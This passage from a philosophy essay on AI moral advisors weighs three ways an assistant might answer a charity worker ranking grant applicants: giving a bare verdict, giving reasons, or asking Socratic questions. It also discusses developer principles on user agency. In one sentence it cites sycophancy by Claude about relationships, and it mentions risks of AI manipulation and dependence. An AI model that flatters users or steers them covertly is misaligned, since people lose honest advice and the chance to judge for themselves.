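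Lara thinks SocrAI could avoid steering by being neutral about moral values and enforcing only standards of good reasoning, such as consistency and accuracy. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, point out that the assistant Lara and Deckers designed is also meant to assess whether a judgement is ethically plausible, which seems to bring in moral content.

Helen has the facts right, and her view needn't contain any contradiction. If she sincerely says that writing a more moving form gives someone a stronger claim, a strictly neutral assistant has nothing left to object to. It is no longer neutral if it keeps questioning her because it thinks claims should depend on need.

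It would be more honest for the AI to say that it disagrees and then ask its questions. Helen would know which way the questions were likely to push her, could argue with the AI's verdict more easily than if it were hidden, and could ask for the best case for her own view. Lara suggests that SocrAI might learn that it can best make a user more precise by letting her finish her argument without pointing out her mistakes. That could work in a lesson, but Helen is about to send out money and needs to know beforehand that her AI objects.

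Jon Rueda, who also defends the Socratic assistant, admits some of these dangers. In the Nautilus interview *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), he says such systems could manipulate people or make them dependent. He would be especially careful with children, who are still developing their autonomy.

Another difficulty is that many people won't want to answer the questions. Lara accepts that users may find the process unpleasant, because they often have to give up a belief. He thinks it will suit people who agree with Socrates that an unexamined life is not worth living. Helen may well agree with Socrates and still not want to discuss the purpose of charity at six in the evening with 30 forms to get through. Like the people in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, she might prefer a judgement.

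### Explanations Helen accepts without understanding

Giving reasons takes less of Helen's time, but the laptop and bridge experiments suggest that she may not use them. She could decide that the point about good writers sounds sensible and still be taking the AI's word for it. She might also believe she now understands, and so have less reason to think further.

The AI could find this out with one question. After giving its reasons, it could ask Helen whether the same objection would apply to favouring applicants who sound grateful on the phone. If she says that gratitude is different because it shows good character, she has missed the point about need, or disagrees with it. The AI would then know which part to discuss. This would take a minute or two, rather than perhaps half an hour for a full Socratic conversation.

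Some moral truths may be too complex for any explanation to help. Landes and colleagues note that people can learn things from an authority that they could never check for themselves, whereas their patience, knowledge and abilities limit what they learn by inspiration. Even ranking by need can be complicated. The AI might compare 30 families' debts, illnesses and children's ages, and Helen may be unable to see why one family came twelfth and another thirteenth.

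Helen could still understand why each of those things matters, and compare a few pairs of families herself. Her position would be worse if a far more capable system discovered a moral reason that no human could grasp. Neither explanations nor questions would help her understand it, so she could only defer or refuse. She also couldn't explain to the family in thirteenth place why it was ranked there. A charity might reasonably prefer a simpler rule that it can explain to applicants, even if the rule ranks them slightly less well. But that preference would be hard to defend if the difference were large enough to leave several families without heating.

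### Using the AI's ranking tonight

Building understanding takes time, and Grace's house is cold now. Giubilini and Savulescu note that people are especially likely to fall short of their own principles when deciding quickly or in an emergency, so an advisor could help most then. If Helen has good reason to think the AI is the better judge, Enoch's argument about minimising the risk of doing wrong implies that she should follow it. A long series of questions would mainly benefit Helen, while Grace would spend longer in a cold house.

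Helen can act on the AI's objection without settling what she believes. Suppose seven families appear on both her list of 12 and the AI's. She could pay those seven tonight, along with Grace, who can't wait, and hold the other four grants until the next day. This is better than holding all the grants, which would leave everyone worse off for a day, or paying all 12 families on her own list, because she couldn't easily ask Tom to give the money back if she changed her mind.

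If Grace's application were the only one the charity had to decide on that night, the AI should say plainly that it thinks she should get the money, and why. Helen could work through the questions later, using last year's applications. She would get practice without putting any family at risk, and she could compare her choices with what happened to the families.

Helen may never return to the question, because once the grants have gone out she has other work to do, and the AI's ranking will be available again next time. Knutzen allows people to defer first only if they think about the question afterwards. The AI could help by raising the question at the start of the next round, before it produces a list. If Helen still relies on its verdict after several rounds and can't say why need should come first, she has been deferring all along.

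### What developers say about users' own judgement

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic similarly asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

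Neither principle requires an AI to keep its moral opinion to itself. The Model Spec also calls for honesty and transparency, and it lets users direct a model's work within limits set by OpenAI and the developer. In Helen's case, these values seem to favour an AI that tells her it disagrees, helps her see why, and leaves the decision to her. A bare verdict would do little to help her understand the objection, and questions that concealed the AI's view would not be very transparent. These values don't determine how long the AI should discuss the matter while Grace waits.

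They also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and models don't always behave that way, as Claude's sycophancy about relationships showed. An AI that helps Helen find reasons for whatever she already thinks could make her feel that she has reached her own conclusion.

### How to test the three replies

Researchers have started to build moral advisors from language models. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for example, presents one that combines several models. Researchers would have to test the user as well as the advice to find out whether such a system improves the user's judgement.

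Researchers could compare the three replies in an experiment by giving several hundred charity workers Helen's instruction and assigning each of them at random to one reply. A fourth group would get no objection, to show how many people would have noticed the problem anyway. A month later, without the AI, everyone would judge the plans for the phone interviews and the dinner speaker and explain their answers.

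If people who had read the reasons did as well as those who had answered questions, the longer conversation would probably not be worth the time. If they did no better than people who had read only the verdict, that would suggest they had accepted the explanation without understanding it. The experiment would need both plans, because someone who had merely learned to distrust emotional appeals would rightly reject the phone interviews but would probably reject the dinner speaker too.
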